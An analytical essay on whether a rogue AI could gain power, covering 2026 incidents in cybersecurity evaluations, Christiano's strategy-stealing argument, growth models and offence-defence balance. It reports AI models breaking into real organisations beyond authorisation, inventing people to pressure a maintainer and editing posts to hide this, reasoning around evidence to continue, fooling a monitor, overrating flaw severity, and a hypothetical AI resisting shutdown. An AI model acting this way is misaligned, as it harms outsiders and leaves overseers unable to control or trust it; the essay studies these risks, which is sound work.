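There was broad agreement at the start of 2026 that AI couldn't yet do any of this. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that existing systems couldn't cause a loss of control. They would need to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Within months, several companies discovered that their models had already been getting into real-world systems.

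### The incidents of 2026

Most of these incidents happened in cybersecurity tests called capture-the-flag exercises. The tester gives a model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag". Testers often switch off the filters that stop released models from helping with cyberattacks, because they want to measure the full extent of the model's abilities.

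In July, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems, and the company found a fourth in August. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Nobody had authorised an attack on a real company. Anthropic had authorised the models to attack a fictional target but hadn't specified which systems were off limits.

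The models behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and got into a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, whose database the model then entered.
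- An internal research model broke into another organisation's systems but stopped when it concluded that they were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from intermediate points, the model usually carried on.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had changed its mind. It reran parts of the Mythos 5 episode with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do harm, but it mostly went ahead anyway and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and had pursued the task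 recklessly.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, had deliberately given its agents internet access so they could download tools and work under realistic conditions. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a similar exercise in July, with seven models. In ten runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a figure that Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also gives, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs.

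In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. UK AISI found no real-world harm, but it warned that the attacks had sometimes come close to succeeding and that human vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped them.

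The institute had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because that hadn't seemed necessary. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to think the task had no legitimate solution. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested the model in simulated versions of the exercise. It often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

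Other cases had little to do with cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude working around restrictions on real websites, including some that belonged to American government agencies. It sometimes got data that required a fee or an access token, and sometimes submitted forms it shouldn't have. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that one model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description. Anthropic judged that all these cases had minimal impact.

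Meta has also said that its models broke into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. OpenAI's case differs importantly from Anthropic's because, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models got round controls meant to keep them off the internet.

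### Two ways to read the incidents

Much of this evidence could support Kapoor and Narayanan. In most of these cases, people had supplied the internet access. The testers had also removed safeguards that protect the public versions of the models. Anthropic believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been offline as intended. It also found that its new monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably catch this behaviour. The principle of least privilege is meant to prevent such failures. After its own incident, UK AISI likewise concluded in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

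The models also did nothing that looked like a bid for control, such as setting up a secret headquarters. In the four Anthropic cases, each model worked alone for between 10 and 34 hours on the exercise it had been set, and never tried to hide its actions. Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the task, even where a model broke into a company to finish it.

But the models could seek power without having it as their final goal. To publish its software, Mythos 5 had to register with the repository, which required an email account. It looked for money to pay for a phone number so that it could open one, failed to get the money, and found a free email provider instead. The sums were tiny and the goal was only to solve a puzzle, but the reasoning was the kind Bostrom predicted in 2012.

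It is also worrying that the controls failed at AI companies and a government safety institute. These organizations knew they were testing dangerous abilities, and they have more expertise in such testing than almost anyone. If they couldn't keep track of what their agents could reach, an ordinary company will probably do worse.

The incidents also cast doubt on the idea that a rogue AI would struggle to stay hidden. UK AISI noticed its agents within about three days, when one used a service that disguises where internet traffic comes from. But Anthropic took until August to find the incident from January, even though its models didn't try to hide. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything. OpenAI's agents began leaving one another unauthorised messages in May, and the company didn't uncover the full extent of their activity until July. In these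 cases the models went unnoticed because nobody was looking carefully enough. Better monitoring should help, but one of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was simulated.

Newer models may be less reckless. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two later models. However, the later models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave in a real one.

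### Deliberate, careless and absent delegation

Both readings are partly true because people gave the models access in different ways. Delegation is deliberate when people choose to give an AI some access, careless when they give access without meaning to or without checking what it includes, and absent when they try to withhold access and the AI gets it anyway.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic's own incidents, in which a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet, with UK AISI's, in which the testers connected them deliberately. Both were delegation, though Anthropic's was careless. OpenAI's models had no permission to use the internet, so nobody had delegated access to them.

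In a single incident, an AI can use access that people gave it or left open, and also do things nobody permitted. UK AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access but never gave them permission to impersonate people. Anthropic carelessly left a connection open, and Claude then used stolen credentials that nobody had given it. So it makes more sense to ask who, if anyone, gave the AI each piece of access than to categorize whole incidents.

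Kapoor and Narayanan's fourth premise, that people extend access only as a system proves reliable, covers deliberate delegation but not access that people give by mistake. Careless delegation is compatible with their third premise, because the people in charge could have closed the connection. But it is evidence against relying on that premise, since people who can control access may still fail to do so.

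Cases where an AI gains power that nobody gave it are the hardest test of the essay's claim, which covers catastrophic power however an AI acquires it. The OpenAI incident doesn't refute the claim, because the models' power fell far short of catastrophic and tighter isolation would probably have stopped them. But after almost any breach, someone can say that better security would have prevented it. The claim is reassuring only if people can build good enough security in advance and still give the systems enough access to be useful.

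UK AISI's case shows how hard that last condition could be to meet. Its agents needed the internet to download their tools, and the same connection let them reach the maintainer of a software project. Finer controls can separate some of these uses, and the institute is now building them. But an agent that books travel or negotiates with suppliers has to contact strangers to do its job, so its owner can't cut off its access to people to keep it from deceiving them.

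## The argument that a rogue AI would be outnumbered by humans with equal AI

An AI that acquired computers, money and helpers without permission would still be one system among many. If humans have AI that is about as capable, and far more of it, they should win. Most of the dispute is therefore over whether the two sides would be equal in other respects.

### Good AI against bad AI

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made this argument to TIME in January 2024. He expected that if somebody built a badly behaved AI, by mistake or on purpose, smarter, good AIs would take it down, much as police and armies deal with dangerous people. He summed this up as "my good AI against your bad AI" and used it to defend releasing models openly, which he argued would make progress as fast as possible and keep bad actors always behind.

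The interviewer objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which nobody would have in a world of open AI. LeCun replied that many Americans own very powerful weapons even though the police have a legal monopoly. But he also called guns a much bigger danger to North Americans' lives than AI, so the comparison isn't very comforting. The good side can stay in charge and still fail to protect a lot of people. That is tolerable only if no single attack does too much damage.

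In LeCun's argument, the good AIs are also smarter than the bad ones, but open release gives both sides the same model. Unless developers keep a better model for the good side, that side's advantage has to come from having more people and more computers.

Outnumbering a rogue AI helps people only if they keep their own AI running. In a role-playing exercise in Washington based on *AI 2027*, the players responded to a rogue AI by unplugging servers worldwide. This took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few scattered computers. The players had also switched off every AI that might have been able to fight it, and they largely agreed that they had lost. The players judged the outcome themselves, so the exercise isn't evidence about what a real AI could do. But it illustrates a dilemma, because people can't both shut down all AI and use AI to defend themselves.

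### Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed a much more careful version of this argument in 2019. He hoped that if misaligned AI controlled 1% of the world's resources and people controlled the other 99%, people could expect to decide what happens to at least 99% of the universe's resources in the long run.

This would follow from what Christiano called the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has a matching strategy that gains it a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means resources and positions, such as money, that can later serve whatever goals their holder settles on. The influence has to be flexible because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas a misaligned AI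 may have had a fixed goal from the start.

Christiano finds the assumption plausible because most plans for gaining influence involve gathering resources, and these plans work for anybody. If a rogue AI makes money by trading shares, an aligned AI can do the same for its owner. Other plans depend on finding allies with the same goals. A majority can copy these plans from a minority, but not the reverse, because a minority has fewer potential allies.

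The name comes from a proof about two-player games such as noughts and crosses, in which both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a strategy that always won, the first player could make any opening move, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if going second. If the strategy required a square that the first player already held, the first player could make any other move instead. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

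No player actually copies another's strategy in this proof, and the proof doesn't show how to play well. It also doesn't apply to chess, where having to move can ruin a good position, or to Go when the second player gets extra points to compensate for moving second.

One reader objected to Christiano's use of the idea by describing a duel between two equally fast gunfighters, one of whom plans to copy the other. The best strategy is to shoot first, and the copier sees it too late to use it. Others replied that the assumption requires only that an equally good strategy was available from the start, not that one side waits to see what the other does. They are right about what the assumption means, but the duel is still a problem for it. If a surprise attack could eliminate the other side, a rogue AI in hiding would know that it had an enemy, while people might not know and so would have no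 reason to attack first, even though they could.

### Taylor's symmetry argument

Christiano took the 99% figure from a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In these games, each player chooses an action, and the rules divide a prize among the players based on all their actions and on some fact about the world that they may not know. No share can be negative, and the shares add up to one. The game is symmetric, meaning that players who swapped actions would also swap shares.

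Suppose that there are 100 players and one of them is a misaligned AI. It follows some strategy, which may involve choosing at random. The other 99 players each follow the same strategy independently. By symmetry, all 100 have the same expected share, *r*. Since the shares add up to one,

100*r* = 1, so *r* = 1%.

The 99 human players therefore expect 99% of the prize between them, whatever the unknown fact is. More generally, Taylor shows that if a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, where *k* is a whole number above one, and knows the other side's strategy, it can get at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation.

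A majority that doesn't divide neatly into groups of the minority's size may get less than its proportional share. Suppose that five players have one coin each and choose red or blue. Everyone who chose the more popular colour gives up their coin, and the others divide those coins equally. Two of the players are allies and choose different colours. If the other three all choose the same colour, they lose everything. If they split two and one, they finish with two and a half coins, so three fifths of the players get at most half of the coins. This effect hardly matters when the majority outnumbers the minority 99 to 1.

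Some games favour the majority. In one of Taylor's games, the prize goes to whoever chose the most popular of *k* actions. The members of a majority can secretly agree on a random action, so an outsider has a 1 in *k* chance of guessing it. With 100 actions, the outsiders can expect at most 1% of the prize, even if they are nearly half of the players. Taylor points out that a small group may find it easier to spy on a large one than the reverse, which would ruin this plan. The 99% result doesn't depend on a secret shared by the whole majority.

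The theorem's main weakness as a guide to real conflicts is that it assumes symmetry, when the dispute is largely about whether people and a rogue AI would be in symmetrical positions. Taylor also notes that the best way to gain resources depends on where one starts. A person who owns a farm can't repeat the actions of an AI that occupies a data centre. People would have to copy how the AI turns its situation into a plan, and Taylor says it isn't obvious how to do this.

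An expected share of 99% can also mean a 1% chance that people end up with nothing, if the winner takes everything and each of the 100 players is equally likely to win. These odds are better than most takeover arguments imply, but few people would accept them for humanity.

*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* uses hedge funds to explain two more ways in which copying could fail. In its example, a fund with $1 million accidentally gives a tenth of it to a competitor. The fund can divide the remaining money into nine funds of $100,000 and have each invest as the competitor does. But the competitor may keep its methods secret, or the methods may require machine-learning engineers whom the fund doesn't employ. If the fund had the competitor's code and data, it could run them even without those engineers. The essay therefore argues that research into how AI systems work internally could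 help people learn an AI's strategies well enough to use them.

### Threats that people can't return

Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail, and regards misalignment as the most important. People who can't build AI that does what they want have no equal AI to fight with. The other ten could be problems even for people whose AI does what they want.

Several of the ten come from human vulnerability. Unlike a rogue AI, people need food, clean air and working ecosystems. A rogue AI could threaten to release an engineered plague, and people's own AI could not make an equivalent threat against it. A rogue AI does rely on power stations and chip factories, as Christiano acknowledges, but people rely on many of them too, so attacking them would hurt both sides.

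An AI that is supposed to do what a certain person wants also needs that person to stay alive and have time to think, whereas a goal such as making paperclips fits in a computer file that the AI can copy and hide. Christiano's last resort is to put people into some kind of storage and revive them when the conflict is over. He thinks this would work but almost certainly won't be necessary, and that most people would be very unhappy about it. Nobody can yet store and revive a person, so it is a weak reply to a threat that might come soon.

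An enemy could also leave the person alive but change what they want. Christiano thinks this might be harder to deal with than physical danger. People can shelter from a plague and may be fairly content to do so, but to be safe from manipulation they might have to stop talking to one another except under strict controls.

Threats can work even if nobody carries them out. Christiano imagines a world in which 99% of agents have one set of values and 1% have another, and the small group threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half. To see why this might succeed, suppose that the large group values the future in proportion to how much of it the group controls. If it gives in, it keeps 50%. If it refuses, it keeps 99% if the threat is a bluff and nothing if the threat is real. With *p* as the probability that the threat is real, refusing is better only if

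99(1 − *p*) > 50,

which means that *p* must be below about 49%. Most people would probably give in much sooner, because they care more about surviving than about how much of the universe they control. The small group risks only its 1%. The large group can't copy the strategy, because nobody would believe that it would destroy its own 99%. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is but says that it could be a big deal.

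Christiano worries less about recklessness. An AI that doesn't mind destroying the world might use dangerous technologies that careful people avoid, but destroying the world on purpose seems much easier than doing so by accident, so an AI that is merely careless adds relatively little to the danger.

### Simple goals

A misaligned AI may also benefit from having a goal that is easy to state. Several AIs with such goals could agree on an exact compromise, for example by giving each goal a fixed weight, and then act together to pursue it. People who don't yet know what they want can't specify a compromise in advance, so they have to set up institutions to manage their shared resources and then argue about how to run them. The AIs could therefore form an efficient coalition with 1% of the world's resources, while people failed to organize the other 99% into 99 equally efficient coalitions. Christiano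 thinks that human institutions are good enough to keep this disadvantage small, and that it can't exceed what a large coalition gains from working together.

Some readers of Christiano's argument were much less hopeful because they expected people to quarrel and to hold back because of laws and taboos that a rogue AI would ignore. Companies coordinate hundreds of thousands of people, so cooperation at scale is possible. But it is hardest when people disagree about what is happening, and a rogue AI would have a strong incentive to encourage such disagreements.

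Simple goals may also be easier to spread. For example, Christiano suggests it might be easier to persuade people to make the universe as complex as possible than to pursue something subtler. Followers of the simple idea could then use persuasion to gain influence, and people with more complicated values couldn't copy them. Christiano considers this advantage more important than people's physical vulnerability, because it could matter even before AI becomes very powerful.

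People also want things other than influence over the distant future, such as comfortable lives now. If an AI with 1% of resources devotes everything to the future and people devote a tenth of what they have, the AI's share of the resources devoted to the future is 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9%. Christiano sees this as a one-time loss, since what people set aside can grow as fast as the AI's holdings. A majority could also tax savers to recover some of the loss.

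The remaining possibilities have less to do with rogue AI. Companies and other institutions might pursue agendas that nobody inside them shares. Values may change from one generation to the next, as they have since the sixteenth century, though Christiano is mostly happy for later generations to decide for themselves. Christiano also considers whether civilisations like ours exist in computer simulations. This would make it harder to say what influence over the future means, but he sees no clear reason why it would favour misaligned AI.

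After going through all eleven, Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is a good enough approximation to start from. One reader thought the same list showed it to be more or less totally false. They could disagree so much because nobody has measured how large any of these advantages would be. Christiano also observes that a large coalition of people could simply stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. This is probably the best reason for optimism, though people would first have to notice the danger and agree on what to do.

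### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai, who has written about AI alignment for many years, doubted that an obedient AI could match a rogue one even in principle. The obedient AI Christiano wanted to build would serve its user's short-term wishes and accept correction. It would have no distant goal, so it couldn't plan directly for one as a rogue AI does. If it left the long-term planning to its user, the plans would be only as good as the user could make them.

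Wei Dai compared this to a game of chess against a superhuman AI. The human player can see that the AI keeps getting better positions but has no idea how to do the same. The only remedy is to let another AI choose every move solely to win, but then the player no longer decides anything.

Christiano answered that short-term wishes can be broad. Instead of asking an AI to start a car company, a user could ask it to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits. Or the user could ask for flexible influence to use later. The AI would know as much as a rogue AI about which resources are worth having. Even if it understood nothing about its user's values, it could look for a plan that would help with many different goals, carry it out, and ask the user what to do with the results.

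This is a good reply to the claim that an obedient AI can't plan far ahead. It is weaker as an explanation of how the user stays in control, because a user who doesn't know which resources are valuable also can't tell whether the AI is gathering the right ones. Christiano answers that the AI should go by what users would want if they had thought the matter through, including how much control they would want to keep. Wei Dai replied that an AI might then conclude, rightly or wrongly, that its user would want it to keep running after careful thought, and resist when the user tried to switch it off. Researchers originally hoped that correctable AI would prevent this kind of resistance.

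People who use AI to defend against a rogue AI can restrict it tightly and risk losing to a system with no such limits, or they can let it plan and act freely and so hand over much of the power they were trying to protect. How bad the second choice is depends on whether their AI is loyal.

### When the AI grows faster

Under the strategy-stealing assumption, a rogue AI shouldn't be able to increase its resources faster than people increase theirs. If it can, starting small won't hold it back for long. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes two investors with $50 each, one of whom triples their money every year while the other doubles it. After ten years, the faster investor has about 98% of their combined wealth.

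The same calculation works for an AI that starts with 1% of the world's resources. Its odds against people, meaning its resources divided by theirs, begin at 1 to 99. Let *g* be the difference between the AI's yearly growth rate and people's, with growth compounding continuously. After *t* years the odds are

(1/99) × *e*^(*gt*).

The two sides are equal when *e*^(*gt*) reaches 99, after ln(99)/*g* years. This takes about 46 years if *g* is 0.1 and about 4.6 years if *g* is 1. The table also gives the results for an AI that starts with much less.

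| AI's starting odds | Years to parity at *g* = 0.1 | Years to parity at *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 99 | 46 | 4.6 |
| 1 to 9,999 | 92 | 9.2 |
| 1 to 999,999 | 138 | 13.8 |

Making the AI a hundred times smaller at the start only doubles the time it takes to reach parity, and so does halving its growth advantage. Outnumbering a rogue AI therefore gains people less time than one might expect, and it is more important to prevent the AI from growing faster than they do.

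A rogue AI could have a growth advantage without being cleverer than people's AI. Suppose that both sides earn 10% a year, but the rogue AI reinvests all of it while people spend nine tenths of their earnings on themselves. The rogue AI's resources then grow by 10% a year and people's by 1%, so *g* is 0.09 and the rogue AI reaches parity after about 51 years. Christiano's view that spending reduces people's influence only once doesn't hold here, because people spend part of their earnings every year. Safety checks could have a similar effect if people's AI had to wait for human approval and the rogue AI didn't.

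The model is greatly simplified. It holds *g* constant, but an AI that made money from a clever trick would probably earn less as others learned the trick or the market filled up. It also leaves out any reaction from others. With *g* at 0.1, the AI would have about 17% of the world's resources after 30 years, and people would very likely seize its assets or disconnect its computers before then. With *g* at 1, it would reach 17% in three years, and governments often take longer than that to act.

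The model also assumes that the two sides grow without fighting each other. A real AI might not need parity if it could cripple its opponents with one attack, and people might not need to outgrow an AI if they could find it and shut it down. Resources also aren't a single quantity, since a rogue AI with plenty of money might be unable to buy advanced chips if every seller refused to deal with it. Even 1% of the world's resources is enormous for an AI that has just escaped, so the lower rows of the table may be more realistic starting points.

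### Decisive strategic advantage

Superior numbers wouldn't help if one system got so far ahead that all the others combined couldn't stop it, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. This advantage depends on what the system can do as well as how much it owns. An AI with 1% of the world's computers might have it if it could develop a new kind of weapon years before anyone else, while an AI with 40% might not.

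A large lead isn't always decisive, and its holder doesn't always use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it didn't take over the world. But that was partly because its leaders chose not to, and a rogue AI might choose differently.

The most common explanation of how a system could get so far ahead is recursive self-improvement, which could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose that capability, measured on some scale, rises tenfold each year and one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. Its AI is then about 1.8 times (10^0.25) as capable as its rival's. If both companies automate their research and progress becomes ten times as fast, the same three-month lead makes the leader's AI about 316 times (10^2.5) as capable.

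The rival in this example still reaches every stage three months after the leader, or sooner if it can steal or rediscover the leader's methods. The leader therefore has three months to make its advantage permanent. It might do a lot with software in that time, but building factories, power stations or an army usually takes longer. A 316-fold lead on an invented scale might also matter much less in practice if each further gain in real ability required a larger increase on the scale than the last.

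### Whether one system could pull far ahead

Kapoor and Narayanan reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI advances so quickly that institutions can't adapt. They accept that AI methods may improve suddenly, but think that benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, and they expect deployment to stay slow. An article from the publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as expecting recursive self-improvement to follow the same pattern if it ever arrives.

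The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for the claim about risks, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during an evaluation, before any customer was involved.

Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that research will speed up in proportion to the number of researchers, human or artificial. The number of papers on AI has been doubling in less than two years, but they don't see new central ideas replacing old ones at the same rate. Researchers tend to crowd around popular approaches, and for decades they neglected neural networks, which now underlie nearly all advanced AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point to an analysis of more than a billion citations that found new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI companies already use AI heavily in their research, so Kapoor and Narayanan expect its role to keep growing gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement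 begins.

Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project reply that their own forecast contains no such moment either. They expect smooth growth that becomes extremely fast. They write that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it." This answers the objection about sudden jumps, because steep growth alone can make a lead dangerous, as in the example of the two companies. But the reply doesn't show that growth will be steep. If automated researchers mostly produce variations on existing ideas, as Epoch AI found the best models did in late 2026, a huge number of them might speed up progress much less than one would expect from so many researchers.

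The two groups also disagree about how quickly AI can learn from the world. Kapoor and Narayanan compare AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. A car can't crash millions of times to learn, and much of what people know about their work isn't written down. Alexander and colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, some after only ten or twenty hours at the wheel. They think self-driving cars took so long because AI needed far more data than a person does, and they see no reason why it should always need more.

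AI research seems to depend on real-world testing more than chess does but less than driving does. Testing a new training method requires no roads or patients and seldom needs a regulator's permission, so the essay's best examples of slow progress aren't good guides to the pace of AI research. But a serious test can occupy thousands of expensive chips for weeks, and an AI would still have to wait for the result even if it thought of the experiment in a second.

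## Whether equal AI on both sides favours attack or defence

A rogue AI that never became much more capable than people's own AI could still do enormous harm if attacking were much easier than defending. The offence-defence balance describes whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more in a given domain. It varies between domains, so the same AI might make a hospital's computers harder to break into but an engineered disease harder to stop.

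### Why equal AI needn't mean an equal fight

A defender has to guard every way in, because an attacker needs only one. Suppose an organisation runs 1,000 systems, each with a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack. If the chances are independent, the probability that all of them withstand attack is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. An attacker who tries every system will therefore probably get into at least one, even though each one is well protected.

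But defenders can search their own systems first and repair them. Suppose that a program has *N* serious flaws and that the attacker's AI would find a share *p* of them. The defender runs the same AI first, finds the same flaws and repairs a share *r* of them in time. The attacker can then use

*Np*(1 − *r*)

flaws. With 100 flaws and *p* at 80%, the attacker has 80 to choose from if nobody repairs anything, 72 if the defender repairs a tenth of them and 8 if the defender repairs nine tenths. If the defender repairs them all, the attacker has none, however good the AI is. Better AI on both sides therefore helps a defender who repairs everything and hurts one who doesn't. In practice two searches never find exactly the same flaws, and even 8 may be plenty for an attacker who needs one.

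The share of flaws repaired in time depends on how long repairs take. Somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and get users to install it, and attackers can use the flaw until then. By convention, people who find a flaw keep the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch comes out. This works only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warn that defenders can no longer count on having this time. They also think cybersecurity has long favoured attackers.

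### Defences outside the model

Kapoor and Narayanan are more optimistic, and fuzzing is one of their main examples. A fuzzer feeds a program unusual inputs until something breaks. Google has added language models to its fuzzers for open-source software, and their essay reports that these fuzzers find potential security problems more effectively than older methods. As with the bug-finding tools in their 2024 book, attackers could use fuzzers too, but defenders gained more from them, partly because they had deeper access to the systems being tested.

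This is compatible with Schneier's view that attackers have the advantage. Fuzzing helps organisations that test and fix their software, but many others run old software that nobody is testing, so the balance can favour defenders at Google and attackers at a small hospital.

The essay makes the same case for defences against phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into giving up passwords. Email filters, browser warnings, operating-system protections and staff training all help, and none depends on knowing who or what wrote the email. For the same reason, Kapoor and Narayanan expect defences against misuse to protect people from misaligned AI. If engineers harden a power station's computers against criminals, a rogue AI will also find them harder to break into.

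This argument is good for an AI attacking from outside, but much weaker when people have already given the AI an account on the network, since an email filter does not stop a program that its owner trusts. Some protection against criminals also comes from their fear of prison, which an AI may not share.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that training models to refuse to look for security flaws could backfire, because defenders would lose a useful tool while determined attackers could train their own models.

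### Resilience or nonproliferation

Kapoor (2026) argues in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that nonproliferation, which means restricting who can have a dangerous technology, would be a poor main defence against AI. Kapoor is replying to the writer Derek Thompson, who agreed that AI would change the economy slowly but thought its dangers could justify stopping companies from selling some products.

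Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and sometimes military force. Kapoor says it was at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the main techniques are public and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A government that wanted to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases, limit access to commercial systems, and keep tightening the rules as AI improved.

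Kapoor compares this to the 1990s, when the US government tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. The government imposed export controls and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

Kapoor would rather spend money on resilience. Governments could pay for AI-assisted security testing at schools, hospitals and power companies that can't afford their own, and reward people who report flaws. If one of these defences fails, the others still work, whereas a single discovery that makes AI cheaper to train could defeat a strategy that relies mainly on keeping it scarce.

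As Kapoor admits, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but defenders usually do. A hospital must choose a security product, find the money, get approval and train its staff, while a criminal can start using a new model on the day it comes out. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence that organisations adopt technology slowly is reassuring about jobs, but it counts against their plan to rely on resilience.

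Kapoor accepts that the transition won't be smooth. When the internet was new, teenagers could take down leading shopping sites and search engines. Resilience also needs many agencies to work together, and Kapoor calls the American government's record on it underwhelming. A few months of restricted access could therefore be valuable, and Kapoor agrees that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. Restricting access conflicts with building resilience only when governments treat it as a substitute.

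### Finding and fixing flaws in 2026

Project Glasswing shows what defenders can do with a head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public for lack of strong enough safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in about a month the partners and Anthropic found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) says that by October Anthropic was reporting at least 129,000 verified flaws from the project's first few months.

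Repairs have been much slower, at least in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its scans of such software, and these were the totals on 2 November.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found, before any checking | 37,966 |
| Flaws that outside security firms confirmed, out of 6,376 they reviewed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
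| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Flaws patched after the report | 629 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them, which puts *r* in the formula above at roughly 0.12, although some of the reports are recent and others will turn out to be wrong.

The security company VulnCheck is scathing about these results. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the only 217 fixes it counts in Anthropic's public ledger with all 37,966 findings. That comparison is unfair because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, the larger number counts every suspected flaw, whether or not anyone has checked it. But VulnCheck is right that Anthropic's figures for fixes, 217 and 629, don't match. VulnCheck also found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected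 19 of 34 published reports because they didn't describe security flaws.

Claude also seems to overrate the severity of the flaws it finds. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Exaggerated reports take up time that volunteers could have spent on more serious flaws.

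The delay has more to do with people than with the difficulty of the repairs. In May, Anthropic said that a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies using an Anthropic product to fix their own code didn't have to persuade a stranger to do the work, and they had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. AI can write patches too, but The Hacker News points out that these can introduce new flaws, so somebody still has to check them.

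Flaws are easiest to fix before anyone depends on the product. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that even quantum computers couldn't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. A key meant to take 2^128 steps to break, for example, would then take 2^64, about 18 billion billion times fewer. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. According to PostQuantum.com, HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

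HAWK was not in use, so nobody had to replace it. If an attacker had found the same weakness ten years later, in a scheme that protected banks and software updates, the repair could have taken years.

### Attacks in 2026

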